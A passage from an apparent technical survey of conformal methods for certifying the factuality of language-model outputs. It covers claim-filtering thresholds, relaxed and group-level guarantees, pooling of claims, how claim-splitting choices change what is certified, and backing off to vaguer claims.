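Much of the nine-point standard deviation between splits would remain even with an unlimited test set. For a target of 80% and 25 calibration responses, the theory implies that the rate a provider actually achieves has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and roughly one provider in six would end up below 73%. Reducing the standard deviation to two points would take about 400 labelled responses.

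On MATH, the filter seems to remove the fewest claims, but the results are the hardest to interpret because it scores each step of a solution separately, even though the steps depend on each other. One problem asked for the sum of all integers that satisfy two inequalities. The correct integers are −8 and −7, which add up to −15, but GPT-4 chose −7 and 7 and answered 0. The filter removed the claim that −7 and 7 satisfy the inequalities, but the filtered solution still ends with the true statement that they add up to 0.

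*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) concludes that judging claims separately is adequate for tasks such as biographies but fails for reasoning, where earlier steps have to justify later ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem by guaranteeing a stricter property, under which a step counts as correct only if the steps it relies on are present too. The filter then requires information about which steps depend on which, and a plain list of claims doesn't contain it.

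## What changes if the guarantee allows some false claims or varies by question?

A provider can keep more text than Mohri and Hashimoto's filter does by promising less. It can allow a few false claims, limit the share of claims that are false instead of the number, or state a lower probability for harder questions.

### At most *k* false claims

The smallest change is to promise that, with probability 1−α, a response contains at most *k* false claims. For each calibration response, the provider then records the (*k*+1)-th highest score among the false claims instead of the highest, since a threshold above that score lets through at most *k*. In the simple scoring model from the previous section, with five false claims per response and an 80% target, the filter keeps 16% of the true claims if no false claims are allowed, 52% if up to one is allowed, and 94% if up to three are.

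Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, allowed up to three false claims per biography in biographies of 8,516 people written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They wanted the guarantee to remain meaningful for obscure people. Someone who reads a 20-claim biography can infer that probably at least 17 of the claims are true, but not which ones. If filtering leaves only three claims, the guarantee holds even when all three are false.

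### At least a given share true

Mohri and Hashimoto offer a version that adjusts to length:

$$P(\text{share of retained claims that are true} \ge a) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

If *a* is 70% and α is 20%, a reader may infer that at least 70% of the claims are true in at least four out of five responses. The other responses could be entirely false.

Shares create a technical problem. Removing a true claim can't increase the number of false claims, but it does increase their share. Take the six claims about Amelia Earhart and suppose that the scorer gives the wrong birth year .85 instead of .62:

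| Threshold | Claims kept | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to .74 | All six | 83% |
| Above .74, up to .80 | All but Atchison | 80% |
| Above .80, up to .85 | All but Atchison and 24 July | 75% |
| Above .85, up to .90 | Aviator, American, solo flight | 100% |

If the provider wants at least 80% of the claims to be true, the unfiltered text passes, but filtering at a threshold of .83 makes it fail. The share of false claims is not a monotone loss, because a stricter threshold can increase it.

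Mohri and Hashimoto deal with this by recording the point above which every threshold passes. Here that point is .85, although the unfiltered text was already good enough. The guarantee still holds because any threshold above the recorded value is safe. Some lower thresholds, such as .78, are also safe, so the filter may remove more than it needs to, and the upper bound from the previous section no longer applies.

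Cherian and colleagues record the lowest threshold that passes, without checking whether stricter ones also pass. For this response, that would be the lowest threshold of all, wrongly implying that a threshold of .83 is safe. They therefore require a monotone loss that is zero for an empty response, which allows the number of false claims but rules out the share of claims that are false.

Mohri and Hashimoto gained little from the partial version, with *a* set at 70% for biographies, 90% for search queries and 80% for mathematics. This may be partly because the output must also meet *a* at every stricter threshold. When *a* is 90%, a false claim is allowed only if at least nine true claims score higher. If the highest-scoring claim is false, the recorded value is the same as under the full guarantee.

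### A limit on the average share

A provider can also bound the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims in an answer. *IntroConformal* certifies that, on average, at least 83% of the retained claims about an image are factual. Such a limit guarantees little about any one answer. Under a 10% limit, up to a third of answers could have 30% or more of their claims wrong. The previous guarantee, in turn, doesn't ensure a low average. If 80% of answers are at least 70% true, the average share of false claims could still be as high as 44%.

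Conformal risk control, the method used earlier for abstention, isn't safe here because it would accept a lenient threshold if the average share of false claims dipped below the target there by luck. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the method can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss is not monotonic. He replaces the monotonicity requirement with a stability requirement, under which adding or removing one calibration example should barely change the loss at the chosen threshold.

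Without further assumptions about the loss, his general bound adds about 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 calibration responses and 101 candidate thresholds, so a provider that aims for 10% can certify only 17.5%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) similarly proves approximate control when the calibration set is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) search in the opposite direction. They start at the strictest threshold and relax it until the average share of false claims on the calibration set, plus a small allowance for the new response, would exceed the target. The search stops there, so a chance dip below the target at a looser threshold can't affect the result.

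In a test on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two more cautious methods, and often many more. The theorem adds an error term that depends on how smoothly the loss, here a response's share of false claims, changes with the threshold. That share jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a plain cut-off. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the method works for text.

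### Guarantees within groups of questions

A single threshold can hide large differences between questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to biographies, with a target of 80% of responses free of errors. The filter achieved 85% for people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, but only 74% for people with rarely viewed ones.

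Cherian and colleagues replace the single threshold with a formula that predicts a threshold from features of the question and response, such as page views or length. They fit the formula by quantile regression. For a 90% target, the regression penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 90% of the recorded values end up below their predicted thresholds. The fit must also include the new response, whose recorded value is unknown, so the method tries different values and uses the largest one that doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with it.

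If the features include a yes-or-no indicator for each group *G*, the guarantee becomes

$$P(\text{at most } k \text{ false claims} \mid \text{question in } G) = 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every group } G .$$

The exact equality requires a little randomness in the threshold. The groups can overlap, so a provider could cover both medical specialties and sources of questions. Someone who asks about a medicine may rely on the rate for questions about medicines, though that rate is still an average over the group. On the biographies, the method came close to its target at every level of the subject's popularity. It kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

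Meeting a guarantee within groups usually means removing more text, so Cherian and colleagues also improved the scorer. They combined four signals: agreement with resampled answers, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position, and the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked for a one-letter verdict. To choose the weights, they calibrated the filter on one part of the data, applied it to another and adjusted the weights to retain more claims. They then used fresh data for the final calibration.

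When the target was for 90% of medical answers to contain no unsupported claims, this raised average retention from 24% to 39%. GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, some of which were written by language models. The guarantee therefore applies to agreement with those reference answers, including any mistakes in them.

### A probability that depends on the question

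Even 39% retention loses most of the answer. Cherian and colleagues also propose fixing how much text should survive and letting the guaranteed probability vary. For the medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims. They ran the filter at many error rates, found the lowest rate at which each response kept enough claims, and trained a model to predict that rate for new questions. They then ran the filter at the predicted rate and reported that rate to the reader.

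One of the questions was how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer included the recommended age, the number of doses, the interval between them, a statement that people should receive the vaccine once in their lifetime, and advice to consult a healthcare provider. The filter deleted nearly all of this answer at a fixed level of 90%, but kept almost all of it at an adaptive level of 63%.

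The 63% is the probability that the answer contains no unsupported claim, not the share of its claims that are true. A patient who only wants to know the interval between doses can be somewhat more confident than 63%, because the interval can be right when something else is wrong, but the patient can't tell from the guarantee how much more.

Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. The lower end is 50% because the researchers chose to cap the error rate at 50%. For the hardest questions, the filter may keep less than 70% of the claims.

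A varying probability is useful only if it is accurate. Cherian and colleagues' method guarantees that among similar questions with stated probabilities between, say, 70% and 80%, the share of fully correct answers matches the average stated probability. For this to hold, the provider must include the stated probability among the features in the threshold formula. In a synthetic test that left it out, the stated probabilities had no relation to the actual success rates, although the two still matched on average.

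Noh and colleagues object that adaptive error rates don't suit high-stakes uses, which need a low error rate fixed in advance. On biographies, their method kept 28% of the claims and left 90% of responses free of errors. Cherian and colleagues' method, set to aim for the same retention, kept 26% and left 72% free of errors. This is a strong argument for a better scorer, but it doesn't settle whether error rates should adapt. For the shingles question, the fixed 90% filter left the patient with almost no answer. A fuller answer with an accurate 63% guarantee can be more useful, as long as the reader sees the number next to it.

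### Multiplying the claim scores

Noh and colleagues keep the promise that a response contains no false claims, but change how the filter decides where to stop. It sorts the claims from highest to lowest score, multiplies the scores together one at a time, and keeps claims for as long as the product stays at or above a threshold τ:

$$p_{(1)} \times p_{(2)} \times \dots \times p_{(k)} \ge \tau .$$

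The product of the original Earhart scores is .98 after "aviator", .95 after "American", .86 after the solo flight and .68 after "24 July". A threshold of .80 keeps the first three claims. If the scores were exact probabilities and errors were independent, the product would be the probability that all the retained claims are true. Neither condition holds, so the researchers calibrate the threshold on labelled responses, and the guarantee doesn't depend on either condition. They set a separate threshold for each group of questions.

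The product takes account of length. If 25 claims each score .98, a threshold of .80 on each claim keeps all of them, but a threshold of .80 on the product keeps only 11. This should reduce how much less protection long responses get than short ones under a shared threshold.

The scores come from three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3), each of which estimates how likely a claim is to be true. Noh and colleagues weight the estimates so that few false claims pass while most true ones do. The table shows the share of claims each method kept at a 90% target.

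| Questions | One threshold (Mohri and Hashimoto's method) | Threshold formula (Cherian and colleagues' method) | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| ExpertQA (several fields) | 13% | 17% | 15% |

All three methods came within about a percentage point of the 90% target, except that the threshold formula reached only 85% on ExpertQA. Its retention there was the highest, at 17%, but the comparison isn't fair because it missed the target.

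The comparison changes both the scorer and the stopping rule. Noh and colleagues found that retention rose when they replaced one model with a simple average of several, and rose again when they optimized the weights, so better scores explain at least part of the gain. They criticize earlier methods for relying on the single highest-scoring false claim. Their own calibration still depends on where that claim ranks, but it also uses the scores of every claim above it.

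Retention figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Cherian and colleagues reported 24% retention on medical questions with Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency scores. Noh and colleagues reported 2% for Mohri and Hashimoto's method on questions from the same benchmark at the same target.

Guarantees within groups still need calibration questions that resemble the users' questions. When Noh and colleagues calibrated on easier medical questions and tested on harder ones, only 65–77% of responses were error-free, depending on the group, against a target of 80%. Giving more weight to the calibration questions that resembled the test questions raised the range to 75–84%.

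### Can claims from many responses be pooled?

Mohri and Hashimoto, Cherian and colleagues, and Noh and colleagues all count a response as one calibration example, however many claims it contains. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count each claim as an example. Their system makes doubtful claims less specific rather than deleting them, and a confidence threshold determines how much less specific they become.

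To set the threshold, they pool the claims from all the calibration responses. For each claim, they record the lowest threshold at which the system would show a correct version, or zero if the original claim was correct. They then take the usual quantile of these values. The guarantee is that, with probability 1−δ over the calibration data, the next claim's chance of being wrong is within ε of the target α, where ε shrinks as the number of claims grows.

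The theorem assumes that the calibration claims and the new claim are exchangeable, which would make two claims from one biography no more alike than two from different biographies. In practice, errors cluster within responses. The new claim usually comes from a response that contributed nothing to the calibration set, so shuffling it with the calibration claims changes the joint distribution. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) describes the same problem in medical databases with several observations per patient.

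Goren and colleagues calibrated on 30% of the prompts. For LongFact, a set of questions on 38 subjects, that means about 23 responses with some 61 claims each, or 1,400 claims in total. A pool of that size can still miss a 1% error target. In the extreme case where all the claims in a response have the same recorded value, the threshold is the largest of 23 values, and a new response has a one-in-24 chance of exceeding it. The error rate is then 4.2%, about four times the target.

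With milder clustering, the average error rate should stay closer to the target, but ε will be too small. For the FActScore biographies, the calibration set has about 55 responses with 50 claims each, or 2,750 claims. At a 10% target, the provider's actual error rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points if claims were independent. If errors in the same response have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, the same as with only 470 independent claims. At a correlation of 0.3, it is 2.3 points.

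Goren and colleagues repeated the calibration 100 times for each model and dataset, and the average error rate was consistently close to the target. This supports the procedure as a practical way to choose a threshold, but it doesn't confirm ε, which concerns how far individual calibrations stray from the average. The researchers saw some variability and attributed it to the small amount of data, but clustering would also contribute.

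Dunn and colleagues propose, as one remedy, drawing a single observation from each group. For text, this means one random claim per response, which restores exchangeability if the new claim is drawn the same way. It also reduces the LongFact calibration set to 23 examples, too few for any error target below 4.2%. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines a hierarchical form of exchangeability for grouped data, so a provider could use all the claims without treating them as unrelated. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends this line of work to a new group in which some observations are already known, as when a reader has checked the first few claims of an answer and is deciding whether to trust the next one.

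A provider that wants to limit the share of false claims can also avoid pooling by calculating that share for each calibration response, as Prinster and colleagues do. Then only the responses have to be exchangeable, but the provider has far fewer calibration examples than if it counted claims.

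## How does the way a text is split into claims change what is certified?

If a list of claims has the same content as a text, the text is true if and only if every claim is true, however long the list is. The text about Amelia Earhart gives the wrong birth year for her, so it can't pass as fully correct however a splitter divides it.

The share of true claims does depend on the splitter:

| How the splitter treats the Earhart text | Claims | Share true |
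|---|---|---|
| Every fact is a separate claim | 6 | 83% |
| "American aviator" is one claim | 5 | 80% |
| "Born on 24 July 1898" is also one claim | 4 | 75% |

A guarantee that at least 80% of claims are true would hold for the six-claim and five-claim lists but fail for the four-claim list, although the reader sees the same text each time.

The split also affects what a filter deletes. When the whole birth date is one claim, the filter can't remove the wrong year without removing the correct day. The split changes the threshold too, because a claim that joins two facts can't be more probable than either fact alone, so a good scorer gives it a lower score. If the scores behave like independent probabilities, the joint claim about the date gets .80 × .62, or about .50, and the highest false-claim score in this answer falls from .62 to .50. Lower values like that bring the threshold down,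 so the filter keeps more text, but true joint claims also score lower and are more likely to be deleted. A provider has to try different splits to find out which keeps more text.

All this assumes that the claims match the text. If the splitter omits something, a reader who gets only the retained claims, merged into an answer, loses that information, as if the filter had deleted it. A reader who gets the original text with a certificate attached may rely on a sentence that nobody checked. A splitter can also hide an error by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a text that gives the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes the correct date into its claim, the claim passes and the text is counted as correct despite the error.

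### How FActScore splits a text

Many later systems follow the procedure that Min and colleagues used for FActScore. A program cuts the biography into sentences. A language model then receives each sentence with an instruction to break it down into independent facts and eight worked examples, seven of them fixed and one chosen because it resembles the sentence. A verifier, the model that decides whether a claim has support, compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. The score of a response *y* is the share of its claims that the reference *C* supports:

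$$\text{FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where *A_y* is the list of claims. (The full metric also penalizes very short responses.) The lists are long. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small fact-checking model of the same name, biographies of 110–150 words yield 26–41 claims, or about one claim for every four words.

The formula gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) points out that FActScore also assumes the split is complete and faithful, so it counts the splitter's mistakes against the model that wrote the biography.

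### The same biographies, split seven ways

Wanner and colleagues took 500 existing biographies from each of 12 language models and changed only the splitter. Their own splitter follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic claim states one property of one thing or one relation between things, and they rewrote FActScore's worked examples by hand to match. Another splitter uses the prompt from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, and a third uses PredPatt, a program that extracts statements from a sentence's grammar. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

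| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims faithful to the sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical atomism | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's, with fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Language model given a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE's | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
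| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

PredPatt's low score comes mostly from its own splitting errors. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". It also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 had the highest FActScore with every other splitter, but came third with PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

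Among the other six splitters, the scores differ by only 2.3 percentage points, even though the longest lists have more than twice as many claims as the shortest. Finer splitting apparently increases the numbers of true and false claims in similar proportions, so the choice among these splitters should matter little for a guarantee about the percentage of false claims. It matters more for a guarantee about their number. At these rates, a biography contains roughly 14 false claims with WiCE's splitter and 29 with the one based on logical atomism, so a guarantee of at most three false claims, like the one Cherian and colleagues tested, would be far stricter with the finer splitter.

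The worked examples seem to matter more than the instruction. Two of the splitters used the same examples with different instructions and produced nearly the same lists, whereas rewriting the examples added about ten claims per biography.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With FActScore's splitter, this raised the score of ChatGPT's biographies from 52% to 60%, although it removed fewer than one claim per biography on average. Refusals probably explain most of the increase, because the dataset includes replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", and claims that a splitter makes from them lower the average score.

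### Does splitting make checking more accurate?

The experimental evidence for splitting is mixed, even though a short claim looks easier to check than a long sentence. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, combined three splitters with three verifiers and measured balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of supported texts that a system accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

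On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the accuracy of AlignScore, a weak verifier, from 55% to 57%, but lowered MiniCheck's from 80% to 71%. On answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4o mini scored 65% when it judged each answer whole, 67% with VeriScore's splitter, and 58% with FActScore's. VeriScore's splitter extracts only verifiable claims and found about five per answer, while FActScore's found nearly nine.

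One text in the study states that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, will depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore's splitter produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the factor affects. VeriScore left the statement out. Hu and colleagues found that FActScore's splitter tends to fragment and repeat claims, while VeriScore tends to omit context. When they had a language model redo the splits after being shown their faults, accuracy with FActScore's splitter on the ChatGPT answers rose from 58% to 67%. So the harm came largely from bad splits, though accuracy with the repaired splits was barely higher than with no splitting.

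Studies use different rules to combine the verdicts. Hu and colleagues accept a text if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores exceeds 0.5, so a text with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 passes. A provider that promises a response without false claims can't use that rule.

*MiniCheck* reports results under the strict rule, which requires every claim to be supported. Across ten human-labelled datasets, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. The best MiniCheck model fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, and six other verifiers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Huang later repeated the test with a splitter trained to be faithful, complete and free of repetition. All seven specialized verifiers did worse with its splits than with GPT-4's splits or unsplit text. Under the strict rule, each additional claim gives a verifier another chance to raise a false alarm.

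Splitting can still help a verifier find evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved accuracy only when each claim came with evidence selected for that claim. Repeating the same evidence for every claim sometimes made results worse.

If the split is too coarse, a verifier can miss a false detail in a claim that is otherwise true. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the verifier repeatedly accepted claims with several parts after finding support for only some of them. A page that confirms Earhart's birthday and birthplace could lead a verifier to accept "born on 24 July 1898 in Atchison", even though the year is wrong. If a model labels the calibration claims, a coarse splitter could therefore make the error rate look lower than it is.

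Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that no single claim size suits every verifier. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it. To vary it, they took claims that people had extracted for FActScore and merged them in pairs. They then measured the verifier's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, confidence was highest on single facts for Llama 3 8B and on claims with four facts for a small T5 model trained for fact-checking.

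They then trained a splitter by reinforcement learning to keep dividing a claim as long as this raised the verifier's confidence. On claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On ChatGPT's claims, accuracy improved little overall and sometimes fell. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, the new splitter gave slightly higher confidence than FActScore's (0.64 against 0.62) but much lower accuracy (65% against 84%). Tuning a splitter to a verifier's confidence can evidently raise the verifier's confidence in wrong verdicts.

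For a factuality guarantee, then, better checking is a weak reason to split a text into claims. The stronger reason is that a filter can delete Earhart's birth year and keep the rest of the sentence only if the birth year is a separate claim.

### Claims that lose their meaning out of context

A claim that reads "She was born in Atchison" doesn't identify anyone, and replacing the pronoun with a name may not be enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses as its main example a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once the claim stands alone, a verifier can find support for it in a document about a different Ann Jansson and pass it, even though the biography is wrong.

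The usual fix is decontextualization, rewriting a claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. But every added detail is something else to verify. Suppose a splitter turns the claim about Earhart's birthplace into "Amelia Earhart, the aviator born in 1898, was born in Atchison." The birthplace is right, but the wrong birth year makes the claim false. The error is now in a claim that may score higher than the birth year did, which could raise the filter's threshold.

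Gunjal and Durrett therefore ask for "molecular" facts, which add just enough context. A rewritten claim must mean on its own what the original meant in the text. Among the rewritings *M* that meet this condition, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support:

$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in M}|\mathcal{E}(m)|,$$

where $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that support every part of *m*. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" does better by this standard than a version with her birth date and club, because few documents about her would mention both.

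Gunjal and Durrett ask GPT-4 Turbo whether it knows of several people with the same name and what would distinguish them, such as a profession or a birth year. The model then adds that detail to the claim to make a "molecular fact". On 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else, the verifier judged 68.7% of the original short claims correctly and 74.7% of the molecular facts. A simpler prompt that added context more freely reached 76.2%, but when Gunjal and Durrett inspected 25 claims, they found unnecessary details in 56% of that prompt's rewrites and in 24% of their own. With molecular facts, the verifier still caught only 39% of the false claims, up from 22% with the original claims.

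In a separate test on ChatGPT answers, they also measured how often rewriting added too much context. Depending on the prompt, 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten claims contained an unnecessary added fact that could make a true claim fail. If such cases were independent, 23% to 78% of answers with 15 claims would contain at least one.

Other systems try to limit these problems. A rewritten claim contains several facts, so *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) asks which of them the verifier should judge. Its method has the verifier judge only the short claim, with the context supplied alongside. The verifier would then judge only Earhart's birthplace and use the context to work out who "she" is. Claimify, a splitter that Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, extracts a claim only when its confidence in the right interpretation is high, so an ambiguous sentence may yield no claim. *Attributable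 by Construction* (2026), on summaries of several documents, warns that rewriting can insert the wrong person, place or time. Its system stores a word-for-word quotation with each claim and drops the claim if it can't find the quotation in the source.

Not every task needs the extra step of adding context to claims. *MiniCheck* found that this step altered between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven datasets but did not change GPT-4's accuracy. The documents in those datasets already matched the claims, so the verifier could usually guess who "she" referred to. A checker that searches the whole web doesn't start with a matching document to guess from.

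### Trivial and repeated claims

A splitter can raise the share of true claims by adding ones that could hardly be false. If it also extracts "Earhart existed", "Earhart was a person", "Earhart was born somewhere" and "Earhart flew", the list grows from six claims to ten, and the share that are true rises from 83% to 90%. All four additions follow from the text, so a test of faithfulness wouldn't catch them. A model could raise its score in the same way by adding obvious sentences to its output.

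Repeating a detail across claims can lower the score if the detail is wrong or raise it if the detail is right. FActScore's splitter often produces claims that build on one another, as it did for John Nash's degrees. For Earhart, it might produce "born on 24 July", "born on 24 July 1898" and "born on 24 July 1898 in Atchison", so that one wrong year counts as two errors.

Core (Jiang et al., 2024) corrects for both. It runs after the splitter and keeps a subset of claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. To judge how informative a claim is, it uses a language-inference model to estimate how likely the claim is, given a trivial statement about the topic such as "Earhart exists" or "Earhart is a person". Less likely claims get more weight, so "Earhart was a person" gets almost none and "Earhart was born in 1898" gets a lot. Core would remove the four additions and leave the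 score close to 83%.

This protects a percentage against padding, but it needs another model and more choices, such as which statements count as empty. Measures of the splitter need similar protection. Wanner and colleagues rate splitters by the average number of faithful claims they produce per biography, and Huang objects that a splitter could score well by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim. Huang adds completeness, which estimates whether the claims together cover the text, and semantic entropy, which groups overlapping claims and is higher when the claims fall into many separate groups. A splitter that returned the text unchanged would do well on faithfulness and completeness but have zero entropy.

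Padding a response with trivial claims can't make a false response true, so it doesn't weaken a response-level guarantee in the same way. But the trivial claims would survive almost any filter and make the filtered response look more informative than it is.

### What counts as a claim?

How a text is split also determines which parts of it need checking. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) extracts claims only from sentences that state facts. Its annotators sorted the 2,907 sentences of 500 Chinese answers into 2,484 facts, 258 opinions, 64 instructions and 101 others, such as rhetorical questions, so 15% of the sentences produced no claims.

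Leaving out an opinion such as "Stephen Hawking is the greatest scientist in history" seems harmless, but leaving out instructions is riskier. "Take two tablets every four hours" is not a factual claim, yet it may be the most dangerous sentence in a medical answer. If a provider showed the original text alongside a guarantee about its claims, the guarantee would not cover the dose. The provider could avoid this gap by having the splitter rewrite the instruction as a claim about the recommended dose.

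Removing a hedge or attribution can reverse a verdict. "According to her licence, Earhart was born in 1898" is true because her pilot's licence gives that year, but the claim is false without the attribution. Recent splitters treat such wording differently. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs its splitter to leave out hedges. The splitter in *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) must preserve uncertainty, attribution, cause and condition wherever they affect the meaning. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in peer reviews, removes speculative statements. Given "Earhart may have been born in 1898", these rules could produce a false claim, a true claim and no claim, respectively.

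Splitting can also easily lose the relations between facts. A splitter might turn "Earhart became famous because she flew solo across the Atlantic in 1932" into "Earhart became famous" and "Earhart flew solo across the Atlantic in 1932", both of which are true. But she was already a celebrity by then, after crossing as a passenger in 1928. The false part of the sentence is the word "because", which appears in neither claim. Hu and colleagues list missing causal, comparative and contrastive relations among the errors that caused verifiers to make mistakes. If the claims omit such a relation, checking them can't establish that the original sentence is true.

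### How far splitters agree

People don't agree on a single correct split, even with instructions. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely among people, among models, and between people and models. The annotators differed most over how finely to divide sentences with "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every claim it applies to. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found that ChatGPT and human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT extracted more in 48 of those 66.

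Annotators can agree on how many claims a sentence contains but disagree about the content of those claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators of scientific papers agreed on the number of claims in 93% of the sentences they shared. Their agreement on the parts of each claim was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was about 0.65 for subjects and objects but only 0.46 for predicates, which state how the two are related.

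The claims a model produces can match the text much more closely than they match another model's claims. Bouchard and colleagues checked by hand 410 claims from the splitter they used to compare claims with sentences. Only one misstated the original answer, and another 13 needed context to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found faults in 11 of 120 splits, but none that invented or omitted content. Correcting the faults changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, but changed the average over all 120 by only 0.006.

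Splitters differ more in what they leave out. *Peerify* compared several models by their F1 score for extracted claims. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 and the small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.707. About 89% of the claims Qwen extracted were right, which implies that it missed roughly two in five of the claims in the text. *Peerify* still used Qwen for its benchmark because the stronger models cost more and had rate limits. Prompts also affect the results. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), giving each model its own prompt, as earlier systems did, opened a gap of up to 0.14 in a similar score.

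### The splitter as part of the guarantee

The ranking argument in Mohri and Hashimoto's proof holds only if the same procedure produced all the scores. If a provider calibrates with one splitter and then switches to another, a new response's highest false-claim score is no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, even if the users' questions haven't changed.

The effect could be large. Suppose the threshold removes every false claim from 80% of responses, and the provider then adopts a finer splitter that doubles the number of false claims, as the one based on logical atomism roughly did compared with WiCE's. If the scores are independent and keep the same distribution, the share of responses without false claims falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Claims cut from the same wrong statement would tend to have similar scores, which would make the drop smaller. Switching to a coarser splitter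 that halves the number of false claims would raise the share to about 89%, but the threshold would then delete more text than the target requires.

A fixed splitter can still be random. A language model may split the same sentence differently on each run, and the guarantee still holds as long as calibration responses and new responses go through the same random process. A splitter that adapts to each text, like Lu and colleagues', is also acceptable if its training ends before calibration begins and uses different data. But as with the scorer, the provider can't change the prompt, the worked examples or the model after calibration. A provider that uses another company's splitter needs a fixed version, because an unannounced update could invalidate the threshold.

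The provider also cannot try five splitters on the calibration set, keep the one that deletes the least text and claim the usual guarantee, because this would favour a splitter whose threshold happened to come out low on those particular responses. It should compare splitters on separate data, then calibrate the one it chooses. If it wants to change splitters later, it can reuse the old calibration responses, but it has to split them again, score the new claims, have annotators label them and compute a new threshold.

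Readers also need to know which splitter the provider used. A statement that 90% of claims are true has no definite meaning unless readers know the splitter's model, prompt and worked examples, and its rules for opinions, instructions, hedges and relations between facts. With a response-level guarantee, readers can see the final text, but they still need those rules to know which statements the guarantee covers.

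## Can uncertain claims be made less specific instead of being removed?

In the worked example of claim removal, the filter deleted Amelia Earhart's birth year because the model was off by one year. A vaguer wording, such as "born in the late 1890s", would have been true and kept most of the information.

The original claim entails the vaguer one, so rewording of this kind is a form of back-off. A series of ever vaguer versions forms a ladder that ends in saying nothing. Suppose a scorer rates the versions like this:

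| Version | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1898 | .62 | No |
| Born in the late 1890s | .85 | Yes |
| Born in the 1890s | .93 | Yes |
| Born in the nineteenth century | .99 | Yes |

The system shows the most specific version that reaches the threshold, which is "born in the late 1890s" at .78. Earhart's birthplace, "Atchison, Kansas", scored .74, so removal deleted it too. If "born in Kansas" scores .88, back-off keeps the state, and the answer says that she was an American aviator born in Kansas on 24 July in the late 1890s.

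### Why the conformal proof still applies

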